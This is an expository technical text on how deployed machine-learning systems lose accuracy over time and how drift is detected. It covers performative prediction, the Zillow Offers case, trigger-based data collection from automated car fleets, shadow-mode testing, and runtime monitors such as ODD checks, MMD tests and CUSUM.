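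Perdomo and colleagues open with the example of a bank that charges applicants more interest if its model predicts that they may default, which makes default more likely. Their formula for a biased coin can illustrate this with invented numbers. Suppose 70% of a risky group and 30% of a safe group would default if everyone paid the same interest rate. A model trained on those data predicts 70% for the risky group, 20 points above an even chance. The bank raises the group's interest rate, which adds a fifth of those 20 points to the default rate and brings it to 74%. The model is now wrong by four points. The bank retrains it and it predicts 74%, so the bank raises the group's interest rate again, and 74.8% default.

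After a few more rounds both figures settle at 75%. Perdomo and colleagues call this state performative stability, because retraining on the resulting data produces the same model. The stable model does not necessarily have the lowest loss. In this example, a model that predicts 83% for the risky group has a slightly lower average squared error, 0.183 against 0.188. Its exaggerated prediction pushes the actual default rate up to nearly 77%, and outcomes are easier to predict when their probability is further from 50%. This model has the lower error even though it causes more defaults, so a low error does not show that a model is beneficial.

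Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining converges if the loss function is smooth and strongly convex (roughly, bowl-shaped with a single lowest point) and if a small change in the model causes only a small enough change in the data. If any of these conditions fails, retraining may never converge. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) extends the convergence result to a broad class of methods that update a model step by step, provided that their average loss approaches that of the best fixed model in hindsight. The original theorem does not cover the deep networks used in camera detectors, because their loss functions are not convex. It also assumes that D never changes, but road authorities introduce new markers whether or not automated cars are on the road.

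In medicine, the feedback is often the purpose of the system. As *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) points out, doctors predict an illness to prevent it. If the treatment works, the patient stays healthy and the correct warning looks like a false alarm in the records. Developers who retrain the model on those records may teach it that such patients are safe. This is concept shift, as described above, because patients with the same features now have different outcomes. The records are accurate, but the new outcomes hold only as long as doctors keep receiving the warnings.

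### Measured losses over time

Holzinger and Colletti measured how much accuracy models lose over time by training them on all data up to a certain date and testing them on every earlier and later period. They repeated this for successive dates and averaged the results over several training runs. They calculated the loss as a model's average score on the period it was trained up to minus its average score on all later periods.

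The oldest data are 37,921 portraits of American high school seniors from 1905 to 2013, which a model must classify as male or female. The medium and large convolutional networks, a standard type of image model, reached about 93% accuracy on pictures from the training period and about 79% on later ones. This loss of nearly 14 points is an average over gaps that range from a few years to many decades, so it is not an annual rate. With the longest gaps, the accuracy of all the models fell to near 50%, the level expected from guessing.

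The most accurate models lost the most accuracy. A small network with no built-in preference for local patterns started at only 69% and lost about 7 points. Holzinger and Colletti attribute this to the features each type of model uses. When they extended the training data from 1950 to 1970, a convolutional network came to rely on small spots around the eyes, which separate the sexes well in one period but may not in another. The simpler network drew on the whole picture. They call their analysis descriptive, and it does not isolate the cues responsible. Model size may also matter, since the smallest networks of three types lost less than the larger versions.

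Performance declined less on the other two tasks. In the second task, models predicted star ratings from the text of Amazon reviews written between 2014 and 2023. They made larger errors on later reviews, especially the models that had fitted the training reviews most closely. In the third task, models sorted scientific papers from 2000 to 2025 into seven subject categories. Most lost only about 3 points from a starting score of 97 to 98. The score is the probability, in per cent, that a model ranks a paper that belongs to a category above one that does not.

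Language models show the same dependence on time. *LLM Evaluation is a Forecasting Problem* (2026) compares models trained on text from different years by how well they predict text from a given test year. Prediction loss grows with the number of years between training and test text, and it grows more when the training text is the older of the two. A deployed model is always in this worse position because it has to handle inputs from after its training.

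*Tracking Adaptation Time* (2026) warns that scores may fall because the later data are harder, even for a model that has adapted correctly, and that the usual measures cannot separate this from a failure to adapt. The language model study avoids this problem by subtracting the loss of a model trained on the test year itself, which leaves the part of the loss that comes from the time between the training and test data. Holzinger and Colletti subtract an average over all periods instead, so part of the decline they report could come from later data that are harder for any model.

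### The failed house-pricing system

The best-known commercial case is Zillow Offers, through which the American property company Zillow bought houses at prices based on an algorithm and resold them. *AI Impermanence* (Brecker, Lins and colleagues, 2025), an interview study on assessing AI systems that change, describes the case as model drift. According to the study, the algorithm overestimated house values because nobody had adjusted it to a changing market, and Zillow noticed too late and lost $304 million.

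In November 2021, Zillow Group (2021) reported a write-down of about $304 million on houses it had bought in the third quarter for more than it now expected to sell them for. It expected another $240 million to $265 million of losses in the fourth quarter and closed its home-buying business. Its chief executive, Rich Barton, blamed the "unpredictability in forecasting home prices" and did not mention an outdated model. In a later shareholder lawsuit, *Jaeger v. Zillow Group, Inc.* (2025), the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit quoted the company's statement that the algorithm's error rate had been "far more volatile" than expected.

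Pricing errors that vary more can cost a company that buys houses just as much as errors that drift upwards, because owners are more likely to accept an offer that is too high than one that is too low. Even if the errors cancel out over all houses, the company tends to buy the ones it has overvalued.

People at Zillow may also have raised the offers themselves. The shareholders' complaint, as summarised by the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Washington in *Jaeger v. Zillow Group, Inc* (2024), alleges that purchasing managers added up to 7% to the algorithm's prices under Project Ketchup, a programme meant to speed up purchases. By a rough calculation, an extra 7% per house would be nearly as large as the write-down. Michigan Public (2021) reported that Zillow bought 9,680 houses in the quarter and sold 3,032, so the write-down comes to about $31,000 for each house bought.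 Zillow's revenue was about $387,000 per house sold, and 7% of that is about $27,000. The managers may seldom have added the full 7%, and the courts have not yet decided whether the allegations are true. Real Estate News (2026) reported in August that Zillow had asked the Supreme Court to review whether the shareholders may sue as a class.

Changing prices probably harmed the model, since the same house was worth a different amount a few months later, a change called concept shift. Zillow also got its labels late, because it learned a house's true value only when it sold the house, and it was buying three houses for each one it sold. But nobody can tell from these documents how much of the loss came from the model, and the case is weaker evidence of drift than Brecker and colleagues suggest.

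Their other example is more sudden. They report, from another source, that a model the grocery delivery service Instacart used to suggest replacements for out-of-stock products fell from 93% to 61% accuracy in March 2020, when the pandemic changed people's shopping habits. A gradual curve fitted to earlier years would not have predicted this drop.

### Why some models stay accurate

The paper-sorting task shows that a model can lose little accuracy over many years. Holzinger and Colletti attribute this to RoBERTa, a general language model that converts the text into numbers for the smaller trained models. RoBERTa had already learned the vocabulary of the topics, so the smaller models gained little from details specific to one period. An earlier benchmark, Wild-Time, showed a decline of roughly 20% on a related task.

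RoBERTa appeared in 2019, so a classifier trained on papers up to 2005 used a language model that had already been trained on much later text. A classifier built in 2005 would not have had that help. The figure of 3 points may therefore be too optimistic as a forecast for a new system, whose pretrained parts have not been trained on text from after its release. The score can also miss errors, because it measures only how well a model ranks papers. A model can rank them correctly while a fixed cut-off for accepting a paper into a category becomes wrong.

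Solozobov cites 2022 work by Eck and colleagues on deployed supply chain models, in which every statistical test for a change in the data gave a highly significant result but none of the changes mattered in operation. With enough data, such tests detect differences too small to affect a decision. *Reliably Detecting Model Failures in Deployment Without Labels* (2025) requires that a monitoring system not raise an alarm over harmless shifts.

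A pretrained model does not guarantee stability either. DeBERTa-v3, another general language model, was the steadiest of all on the Amazon reviews, but it lost 6.5 points on the scientific papers, about twice as much as most of the others. So stability depends on the combination of model and task. Accuracy tends to last where the right answer for an input stays the same and the features that the model relies on change slowly, as with the topic of a paper. It declines where those features change with fashion, as in the portraits, or where the right answer changes, as with house prices. A detector of standard traffic cones will probably stay accurate until road authorities change the standard. Its accuracy will then fall as quickly as crews replace their cones.

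## Collecting data from systems in use

A manufacturer can learn from the road authority how quickly crews are replacing cones with panels, but it needs data from its own cars to find out how often its detector misses a panel. A car has to discard nearly everything its sensors measure, so the choice of what to keep determines which failures the manufacturer can find.

### From the sensor to the safety engineer

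An invented example shows why cars discard so much data. If a car's sensors produce 100 megabytes per second after compression, ten hours of driving produce 3.6 terabytes. Uploading all of it over a mobile connection of 50 megabits per second would take 160 hours, while a 20-second clip would take about five minutes. Cars therefore tend to log small signals such as speed, braking and error codes all the time, and to save camera and laser scanner data only when a preset condition, called a trigger, is met.

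*A Domain-Specific Language for LLM-Driven Trigger Generation in Multimodal Data Collection* (Reis, Rigoll and colleagues, 2026) describes an experimental system of this kind. A cache in the car holds the latest values for the scene and the vehicle. Each trigger combines yes-or-no conditions, such as "more than five people in view", and a program checks the triggers against the cache at a set rate, for instance twice a second. If any trigger is met, a logger stores the contents of the cache and notes which triggers were active. Engineers can also describe what they want in ordinary language, and a language model turns the request into a trigger in a fixed format.

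*From Big Data to Fast Data* (Reis, Henle and colleagues, 2026) sorts triggers by what they respond to. Rule-based triggers compare a raw signal with a threshold, for example to detect hard braking. Semantic triggers detect a recognisable object or scene. Error-based triggers respond to a difference between expected and observed behaviour, which could include conflicting camera and laser scanner readings of an obstacle, or a human taking over. Other triggers compare new data with an existing dataset and select data that is rare or for which the model's output is uncertain.

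For *My Precious Crash Data* (2025), Sandhaus, Hwang and colleagues interviewed twelve people in 2023 who work with data from cars, each at a different organisation. Engineers at these organisations can remotely change a car's collection settings to capture a particular scene, such as one vehicle overtaking another in a tunnel. They also record when drivers take over, and collect remarks from safety drivers in test cars, such as "uncomfortable side swerve". One engineer's team looked for people lying on the ground, because cyclists and motorcyclists usually end up there after a serious collision.

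In the roadworks example, suppose a car approaches a lane closed with panels. The camera's detector finds nothing, but the laser scanner detects solid objects. This mismatch triggers the car to save the seconds before and after it, and the car uploads the clip when it has a good connection. Many cars may have passed the same site, so the manufacturer's software first removes near-duplicates. A person then draws a box around each panel and marks the lane as closed. The clip goes into a database with the software version, the trigger and the ODD conditions at the time. A safety engineer can then check whether the misses began with a particular release or happen only in rain. Waymo needed to know which version its cars were running to trace its school bus failures to one release.

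The engineer also needs to know how many closures the cars passed without trouble, because 100 misses are far worse in 1,000 closures than in 100,000. Triggers don't provide the total number of closures, and the cars can't count the ones they fail to recognise, so it has to come from another source, such as the road authority's notices.

Street recordings also show faces and number plates. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, a picture of an identifiable person is personal data. A company needs a legal basis and a stated purpose for keeping it, and may not keep it in identifiable form for longer than the purpose requires. These rules fit poorly with how engineers work. Sandhaus and colleagues found that engineers return to old recordings repeatedly and often see their value only later. Most interviewees already blur faces, and some companies process data inside the car so that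 less of it leaves. Blurring can remove useful information, such as which way a pedestrian is looking.

### A research pipeline in detail

Most companies keep their data pipelines secret. In *Mcity Data Engine*, Bogdoll, Ananta and colleagues (2025) published the code for theirs and described one complete run, which aimed to improve a detector of pedestrians and cyclists. Their pictures come from fisheye cameras above intersections in Ann Arbor, Michigan, rather than from cars, but a car manufacturer would need much the same steps.

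The cameras' pictures go into cloud storage, where engineers can select them by date. To filter for pictures worth labelling, the team tested twelve general-purpose detectors, which search for any object a user names, on 1,260 pedestrians and cyclists that people had already labelled. It chose five detectors and counted a person or cyclist as present only if at least three agreed. This removed 56.54% of the incoming pictures. Keeping only pictures with several people or cyclists raised that to 99.34%.

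The team labelled 100 of the remaining pictures by hand and added them to the old dataset, which then contained 2,352 labelled people and cyclists. It set aside a fifth of the data for validation and trained a small detector on three versions of the rest: the old pictures alone, the old and new pictures without dense crowds, and all the old and new pictures. The software can also export some types of trained model to computers at the roadside for use there.

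The filter saves a lot of work, but it can miss pictures that contain people. On the labelled pictures, each of the five detectors found only between 25% and 44% of the pedestrians and cyclists. Requiring three detectors to agree removes false alarms, but probably misses more real people. If the detectors overlook a cyclist, the picture counts as empty and no human sees it, so the new training data will tend to lack the cyclists who are hardest to detect.

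Labelling takes so much time that companies often start with known failures. An engineering manager told Sandhaus and colleagues about reviewing every image on which a model had failed, working out why, and adding more images of the same situation to the training set. *DriveFoundry* (2026), a technical report from the carmaker Xiaomi, describes a more automated version, in which a model that handles both text and images drafts labels for confirmed failures and experts correct them. The labels cover other manoeuvres the car could have made as well as the one it chose, so engineers can tell whether the software left a better manoeuvre out of its options or included it but rated it too low. The engineers train the next version on the corrected cases and a sample of older data, then test it to find the next failures.

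### Testing a new model in shadow mode

In shadow mode, a new model receives the same sensor data as the active model but does not control the car. Software compares its outputs with those of the active model or the actions of a human driver, and a large difference can trigger a recording. Ullrich and colleagues describe how Tesla uses shadow mode in customers' cars. The company collects data, labels them automatically, adds to its tests, retrains and evaluates the network, and then puts the new version into shadow mode again.

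A version of the roadworks detector trained on panels could therefore run in thousands of cars before it steers any of them. Comparing the new version with the old one can also expose a regression, a case that only the old version handles correctly. *Deep Learning Approaches for 3D Medical Scene Completion* (2026) recommends the same comparison for models that fill in missing parts of a 3D scene.

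Shadow mode cannot find mistakes that both models make. Suppose the old detector misses 30% of the closures marked with panels and the new one misses 5%. If their misses are independent, both miss the same closure 1.5% of the time. If the new detector fails only where the old one also fails, both miss 5% of the closures. The two would then differ on 25% of the closures, and the new detector would be right each time, so an engineer who looked only at the differences would conclude that it is always right.

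The comparison is also limited when the new model plans manoeuvres. If the model would have braked two seconds earlier, the cars behind would have reacted, and the rest of the recording no longer shows what would have happened. The comparison is most reliable for detection and for the first moments of a manoeuvre. Engineers need a simulator or a test track to test what follows.

### Errors that trigger no recording

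Many data-collection triggers depend on some sign of trouble. A detector can classify a closed lane as open with high confidence while the laser scanner gets too few reflections from a slim panel to show that the lane is closed. If the car then enters the lane smoothly and nobody takes over, no trigger is met. The most dangerous errors can therefore be missing from the field data.

A more sensitive trigger for unfamiliar scenes only partly helps. *From Big Data to Fast Data* points out that most such triggers use a fixed definition of normal that developers derived from older data. The paper proposes that the car keep a running summary of the dataset, compare it with a target, and save a scene if it would bring the dataset closer to that target. A car that had already saved enough scenes of panels in sunshine would then wait for panels in rain. The concept has not yet been validated on the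 road, and it works only if the car's software can represent the feature that matters.

Random sampling avoids this problem because it does not depend on the model's output. Relying on triggers can make the miss rate look too low. Suppose a fleet drives 50 million kilometres in a month and passes 10,000 closures, a tenth of them marked with panels and the rest with cones. At the miss rates used earlier, 0.5% for cones and 30% for panels, the fleet misses 345 closures. If triggers record only 245 of these, the manufacturer will calculate a miss rate of 2.45% instead of 3.45%, with no sign that 100 cases are missing.

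A random 1% of the distance driven would contain about 100 closures and three or four misses. At 100 km/h, that is 5,000 hours of video, or 900,000 clips of 20 seconds. Reviewing them at one minute per clip would take 15,000 hours.

The manufacturer can get a much better estimate by combining the random sample with the road authority's announcements of planned lane closures. If cars save one in twenty passes at these sites, whatever their software reports, reviewers get 500 clips with about 17 misses. That gives an estimate of 3.45%, plus or minus about 1.6 percentage points, which is clearly above the permitted 0.5%. The real uncertainty would be larger, because several cars may pass the same site in the same light, and the sample leaves out unannounced emergency closures.

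Another option is to have a second model evaluate the driving. According to *Dataset Safety in Autonomous Driving* (2025), Waymo uses a "Critic" model to flag poor driving in more than 100 million miles driven by its cars, and feeds these cases into a simulator for further training. A critic may detect from the later part of a recording that a car was in a closed lane. But if it was trained on the same pictures as the detector, it may also fail to interpret a panel correctly, so the random sample is still necessary.

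### Places where the fleet does not drive

Field data are also subject to selection bias, so the recorded cases differ systematically from the ones engineers want to know about. A fleet collects data only on the roads it uses. One interviewee told Sandhaus and colleagues that automated cars in the San Francisco Bay Area "just collect the same data over and over". Driving more kilometres on the same streets does not help a manufacturer learn about roadworks in another region.

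Restricting a system's operational design domain (ODD) also reduces the data it collects from the excluded conditions. When Waymo stopped freeway driving in November 2026, its robotaxi service stopped producing the recordings of freeway closures that its engineers needed to test a remedy. A company in this position can send out human-driven cars with the software running in shadow mode. It can also stage closures on a test track, but these will contain only the closure markers its engineers thought of.

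Recordings from other manufacturers would cover more places. Sandhaus and colleagues found that companies rarely share them beyond what the law requires, mainly because the data reveal how a company defines safety, how its models work and where they fail. Data from another manufacturer may also be unsuitable. *From Big Data to Fast Data* cites ISO/PAS 8800, a specification for AI safety in road vehicles, which warns about reusing data from different sensor arrangements and notes that datasets become outdated as new kinds of vehicle appear.

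Police officers, road crews and bystanders don't depend on a car's triggers, so they can see failures that the car treats as normal driving. The first federal investigation of Waymo's behaviour around school buses followed a video from Atlanta, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026). Coverage from sources outside the industry is uneven, because people film a car that passes a school bus but seldom one that brakes slightly late. Official crash reports often lack the details an engineer needs. Sandhaus and colleagues note that the datasets compiled from them omit the exact time of a crash and the car's speed at impact. Outside sources are useful for learning that a problem exists, but engineers then need the company's own recordings to find its cause.

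### Labels that arrive late or never

Label delay is the time between a model's output and when someone learns the right answer. Any error rate calculated from labelled cases is out of date by at least that long. In the earlier example, the detector's overall recall fell below the required 93% when panels made up about 10% of the markers. If their share grows by five percentage points a month, recall falls below 93% after about two months. With a six-week labelling backlog, the manufacturer finds out when the share is about 17% and recall is down to about 91%.

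The backlog matters less if reviewers label a small random sample of the newest clips first. Automatic labelling is faster still, and Bogdoll and colleagues suggest using accurate but slow models for it. Such a model can also use pictures taken a few seconds later, when the car was close enough for the panels to show clearly. People still have to check some of its labels, since it may repeat the detector's mistakes.

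Lenders cannot speed up the outcome of a loan, and the earliest labels are misleading. A borrower can default after three months, but a lender learns that a two-year loan has been repaid in full only after two years. Defaults are therefore overrepresented among recent loans with a known outcome. The lender can correct for this by comparing loans of the same age, for example this year's loans after six months with last year's after six months.

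Some labels cannot be obtained from a system in use. When a safety driver takes over, nobody learns whether the car would have stopped by itself. Engineers can replay the scene in a simulator, but the answer depends on how well the simulator models the other road users. The raw data also have no label for a failed takeover, so analysts must define it themselves, one data scientist told Sandhaus and colleagues.

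In medicine, successful treatment can make many correct warnings look like false alarms in the records. Suppose a model warns about 1,000 patients, of whom 400 would become ill without treatment. Doctors treat all 1,000 and prevent 300 of the illnesses, so the records show 100 cases. The warnings were right for 40% of the patients but appear right for only 10%. A hospital that monitored the lower figure might switch off a useful system.

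The cleanest way to collect outcome data is to run the model in shadow mode, before doctors see its warnings, so that it doesn't affect the outcomes. But these data become outdated like any others. Hiding a random share of warnings later would provide fresh data, but this is hard to justify if an effective treatment exists. Hospitals can at least record whether a doctor saw the warning and what treatment followed. Comparing treated with untreated patients can still be misleading, since doctors may have left some untreated because they looked healthy.

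### Near misses and injuries

Injuries are a lagging measure, because they show a problem only after it has done harm, and they are rare. If the accepted rate were one injury per 10 million kilometres, a fleet would have to drive about 30 million kilometres without an injury to show with 95% confidence that it meets the limit. Near misses and detection errors, which are leading measures, occur much more often and can give a warning before anyone is injured, but they are useful only if they are connected to the harm.

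The best evidence for hard braking as a sign of crash risk comes from human drivers. Li, Shahane and colleagues (2026), in *From Lagging to Leading*, compared hard-braking events from cars using Google's navigation with ten years of police-reported crashes in California and Virginia. About 18 times as many road segments had hard-braking events as had reported crashes. Segments with more hard braking also had more crashes per mile, after allowing for road type, ramps and number of lanes. One merge between two Californian freeways had more than 80 crashes in ten years, and its rate of hard braking was over 70 times the state's freeway average.

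The link between hard braking and crashes is much stronger in Virginia than in California. If the statistical model uses natural logarithms, twice as much hard braking goes with about 17% more crashes in Virginia and 1.4% more in California. The braking data come from recent months and the crash data from earlier years, so the comparison mostly identifies roads that have long been dangerous. *Measuring Braking Behavior Using Vehicle Tracking and Camera-to-Satellite Homography Rectification* (2026) cites a smaller study that found a strong correlation between hard braking and rear-end crashes over four and a half years at eight intersections with traffic lights.

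Neither result shows that a software version with less hard braking injures fewer people. Li and colleagues cite two conditions for using near misses in place of crashes: the two should have similar causes, and they should rise and fall together. Hard braking fails the first condition when a car overlooks a row of panels, because the car then doesn't brake at all. Retraining might even make the detector less sensitive, which would reduce hard braking but make the roadworks more dangerous. For road workers, the share of announced closures that the car fails to recognise is a better leading measure, because a miss can lead directly to a collision. To estimate the risk of injury from that share, the manufacturer would still need to know how often workers are in the lane and how often the car stops for them anyway.

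### Who needs which data

A safety engineer may ask for a quantity that no sensor can measure. Schubert, Loba and colleagues (2026) address this problem inside the vehicle in *Coordinating Stakeholders in the Consideration of Performance Indicators and Respective Interface Requirements*. During a German research project with about 40 institutions, they developed a process for choosing performance indicators, which are measurable quantities that describe how well a part of the system is working.

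In their example, safety engineers want to know the probability that a car fails to detect a pedestrian at a crossing. The car cannot measure this while driving, because it has no record of the pedestrians it fails to detect. The function experts, who build the detector and know how it fails, therefore propose substitutes, such as how much several versions of the model disagree, or the time of day, the weather and the car's speed. They also add indicators that the safety engineers might not think of, such as hardware temperature or a signal that the camera is unusable. System architects then determine whether the car's software and hardware can deliver each value in time. A coordinator removes duplicates and keeps a common list that gives each indicator's description, unit, possible range and, preferably, uncertainty.

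The process matters for data collection because an indicator cannot be collected without an interface. If the detector calculates its uncertainty but does not pass it on, no trigger can use it and no engineer can look it up after an incident. Adding the interface later may require changes to several parts of the car. In the project, people were often unsure which information others needed, and function experts felt that supplying it was an extra burden. Explaining the reason for each request helped. The project's documentation tool still could not formally link each interface to the requirement behind it.

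Schubert and colleagues leave the thresholds for these indicators and the monitoring of whole fleets to later work. Their substitutes also have the weakness described above, because several versions of a model that all learned from cones may agree that a lane marked with panels is open. The safety engineers would also have to request the random sample of announced closures, and the architects would have to provide a way to start a recording at a given place, whatever the detector reports.

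## Detecting that conditions have left the approved range

Field data take days or weeks to reach an engineer, but a car that drives into thick fog has to react within seconds. Operators therefore need monitors inside the car as well as statistics for the whole fleet. The simplest monitor compares measured conditions with the written limits of the operational design domain (ODD). Other methods detect single inputs that differ from the training data, or changes that appear only across many inputs.

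### Comparing conditions with written limits

An ODD monitor needs a limit and a measurement for each condition. *Runtime monitoring of operational design domain to safeguard machine learning components* (Torens, Jünger and colleagues, 2025) describes a monitor for an air taxi whose camera checks that nobody is standing on the landing pad. The team tested it with a drone and puppets on a German airfield. The drone could fly at up to 100 metres and 15 metres per second, but the person detector was limited to altitudes of 20 to 50 metres, speeds of up to 10 metres per second, camera tilts of at most 10 degrees, and positions inside a boundary drawn on the map. People cover fewer pixels when the camera is higher, and speed can blur them. The team set the limits using its available training data and engineering judgement.

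Under the European Union Aviation Safety Agency's definition of the ODD, which Torens and colleagues quote, the range of one parameter can also depend on the value of another. A car might be allowed to drive at 130 km/h and to drive in heavy rain, but not to do both at once. A monitor that checks speed and rain separately would miss this combination.

Engineers can verify such rules much more easily than a neural network, but the rules only cover conditions that are measured. Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, studied a detector that finds the runway in pictures taken during landing. Their operational design domain (ODD) requires clear daylight without fog or rain. The dataset records the aircraft's position and attitude but not the weather, so their ODD monitor could check only position and attitude. When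 they added artificial fog to the pictures, the monitor could not detect it.

The problem is worse if the monitor depends on the same perception as the driving function. SafeTRANS's *Roadmap on Foundations for Safety and Explainability of AI based Safety-Critical Applications* (2023) gives the example of a motorway function that may run only on stretches without roadworks. The car itself has to detect signs of roadworks early enough for the driver to take over. Such a limit would not have stopped the Waymo cars that entered a construction zone in Phoenix in April 2026 because, according to the NHTSA filing, they did not recognise the ramp closure signs.

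Information from outside the car can help with detection. Waymo's remedy included operational changes to better identify planned construction zones, and its flood restrictions used weather controls and maps, so neither measure relied only on what the car's sensors could detect. But some closures are not listed in advance. Rivers reports that in November a Waymo car tried to overtake police who were slowing freeway traffic with a rolling roadblock, and briefly drove onto the shoulder.

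*Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data* (2026) points out that even a perfectly enforced ODD only approximates the conditions that matter. For example, if road crews replace cones with panels while the road type, speed and weather stay within their limits, the monitor will not react unless the ODD specifies the type of marker.

### Recognising unfamiliar inputs

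Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection identifies unusual inputs without a written list of conditions. Engineers choose a score that measures how unusual an input is, calculate it for familiar data, and set a threshold that only a small share of those scores exceed. In operation, the system rejects any input whose score is above the threshold.

The monitor built by Dario and colleagues measures each picture's brightness, saturation, entropy (amount of disorder) and amount of edges. It fits a curve to the training values of each property and flags a picture if any property falls in the extreme tails. If each tail contains 1% of the training pictures and the four properties are independent, the monitor will flag about 8% (1 − 0.98⁴) of familiar pictures.

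The threshold sets the monitor's false alarm rate, the share of familiar inputs it rejects, but does not determine how many unfamiliar inputs it catches. At ten pictures per second, even a 1% false alarm rate means one false alarm every ten seconds, so a practical system would have to wait for several suspicious pictures before stopping the car.

It would be convenient to use the model's own confidence as the score, but a model can be very confident about an input unlike anything in its training data. Many classifiers calculate confidence with the softmax function. For two possible answers with internal scores a and b, the confidence in the first is

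eᵃ / (eᵃ + eᵇ)

The confidences in the two answers always add up to 100%, so none can go to "neither". If score a is 2 points higher than score b, the confidence in a is 88%, and a 6-point lead raises it to 99.8%. Training places the boundary between the two answers where it separates the training examples well. It does little to control the scores far from those examples, where one answer's lead often keeps growing. An object whose features lie three times as far from the boundary as those of a typical cone could therefore get 99.8% confidence where the cone gets 88%. SafeTRANS lists this overconfidence as an open research problem, especially for inputs unrelated to the model's task.

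When an object detector overlooks a panel, it reports no object, so a monitor that checks the confidence of each reported object cannot catch the error.

Some monitors instead check values inside the model. Dario and colleagues recorded the values in the detector's last layer for correct detections, grouped them and noted each group's range. Their monitor rejects a detection whose values fall outside all the ranges. They classify this as a separate kind of monitor because it checks for signs that the model is failing, whether or not the input is unusual.

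They tested all three monitors on 2,212 synthetic pictures of 79 runways that were not in the detector's training data. The detector made an error on 20.2% of the pictures, by a strict standard that also counts marking a runway's position inaccurately as an error. The table is calculated from their results.

| Monitor | Pictures rejected | Share of all errors caught | Detector wrong on rejected pictures |
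|---|---|---|---|
| ODD limits | 20.5% | 23% | 22% |
| Unusual picture properties | 19.1% | 20% | 21% |
| Values inside the model | 10.6% | 20% | 38% |
| All three | 40.8% | 48% | 24% |

Dario and colleagues emphasise that the three monitors together catch about half of the errors, but this is partly because they reject two pictures in five. The detector would be wrong on 20% of pictures rejected at random, and the first two monitors hardly do better than that. Only the monitor of the model's internal values picks out errors reasonably well. The detector still errs on 18% of the pictures that pass all three checks.

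The comparison is somewhat unfair to the ODD monitor, which is meant to keep the system within its limits even where the detector happens to work. The check on picture properties was also deliberately simple. But Dario and colleagues conclude that the monitors reject too many good pictures to be used in safety-critical systems.

The second test used artificially damaged pictures. With mild random noise, the detector failed on 32% of them, and the check on picture properties caught every failure, but it did so by rejecting nearly all the pictures, including those that the detector handled correctly. With a medium blur, like that of frosted glass, errors rose to 39%, but the check rejected only 19.4% of the pictures, almost the same share as without the blur. The blur hardly changed the properties that the check measured.

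More complex detectors can learn from data what a normal scene looks like. *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data* leaves them out because a learned monitor also has to be trained and assured, and would need its own ODD.

### Comparing old and new samples

A month in which most pictures show wet roads may be cause for alarm, even though a single such picture is not. A two-sample test compares a recent sample with a reference sample, such as the test data used for approval, to assess whether chance could explain the difference.

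In the earlier example, 60% of the roadside objects in the test data were orange. If 78 of the next 100 objects are orange, the share is 18 percentage points higher. Chance alone would make the share in samples of 100 vary by about 5 points (one standard deviation), so an 18-point difference is very unlikely without a shift.

Pictures have too many features for a comparison of one share. A common measure for them is the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD). It requires a function that rates how similar two pictures are, often based on features that a neural network extracts. In its squared form,

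MMD² = average similarity within the old sample + average similarity within the new sample − 2 × average similarity between the samples

If both samples come from the same distribution, pictures from different samples are as similar as pictures from the same sample, so the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) is close to zero. To find out how large the MMD can be by chance, the analyst mixes the samples, splits them at random many times and recalculates the MMD each time.

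*Data Shift of Object Detection in Autonomous Driving* (2025) found that a detector trained on daytime driving pictures performed much worse at night. It used maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) to compare generated pictures with real ones, and suggests that such measurements could show when a model needs retraining. However, MMD measures how different the pictures are, not how much accuracy the detector loses, which depends on whether it relies on the features that differ.

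### How soon a fleet can detect a doubled risk

An operator can also monitor outcomes directly. In an invented example, a fleet has one serious event per million kilometres until a change on the roads doubles the rate. Over 10 million kilometres, the operator expects 10 events before the change and 20 after it. If events are independent, the actual counts follow a Poisson distribution. An alarm set at 16 or more events goes off in about 5% of periods without a change and detects the doubling about 84% of the time.

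Raising the threshold to 19 cuts false alarms to less than 1%, but the alarm then catches the doubling only 62% of the time. Smaller changes are much harder to detect. If the rate rises by 20%, the alarm at 16 goes off in only about one period in six.

At 200 km per vehicle per day, 100 vehicles need 500 days to drive 10 million kilometres, while 2,000 vehicles need 25 days. In both fleets, about 20 serious events happen over that distance, ten more than without the change. To detect the change sooner, a small fleet needs a more frequent warning sign. If a certain kind of near miss happens 50 times as often as a serious event and its rate also doubles, 100 vehicles can record about 20 cases in 10 days.

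Assuming that events are independent is optimistic, because they can cluster. Seven Waymo cars entered closed freeway lanes on one day in May 2026, and a cluster of that size could raise a count from 10 to 17 without a lasting rise in the rate.

Fixed periods have another disadvantage. If the rate doubles halfway through a period, the expected count is only 15 instead of 20, which is below the alarm threshold. The cumulative sum, or CUSUM, which the statistician E. S. Page introduced in 1954, avoids this by updating a running total after each new measurement:

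S_t = max(0, S_(t−1) + x_t − k)

Here x_t is the newest measurement, such as the number of serious events in the last million kilometres, and k is a value between the normal average and the average the operator wants to detect. The alarm goes off when S_t exceeds a threshold h.

In the illustration, k could be 1.5 and h could be 5. At the normal rate, each measurement lowers the total by 0.5 on average. The total cannot fall below zero, so a long quiet period does not offset a later increase. After the doubling, the total grows by 0.5 on average. If it starts at zero and the next six counts are 2, 3, 1, 2, 4 and 3, it goes to 0.5, 2, 1.5, 2, 4.5 and 6, and the last value triggers the alarm because it exceeds h.

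With these settings, and assuming independent events, CUSUM gives a false alarm roughly once every 400 million kilometres and detects the doubling after the fleet has driven about 10 million kilometres on average. The test with fixed periods gives a false alarm about every 200 million kilometres and takes about 12 million to detect the doubling. CUSUM does better on both measures, but choosing its settings requires knowing the normal rate and the size of the change that matters.

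### Limiting false alarms over a system's whole life

CUSUM will raise a false alarm if it runs long enough, and its usual guarantee covers only the average time until that happens. Conformal test martingales offer a stronger guarantee, that the probability of ever raising a false alarm stays below a chosen limit however long the monitor runs. *Monitoring for Shifts at Unknown Times* (Liu, Prinster and Orabona, 2026) explains the method as a series of bets.

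The monitor calculates a score for each new input, such as the model's uncertainty, and ranks it against reference scores from before deployment. The rank p runs from 0 to 1. Without a shift, all ranks are equally likely and average ½. An imaginary gambler starts with one unit of money and bets that the ranks will be unusually high or low. After each input, the gambler's wealth changes by the factor

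1 + η(p − ½)

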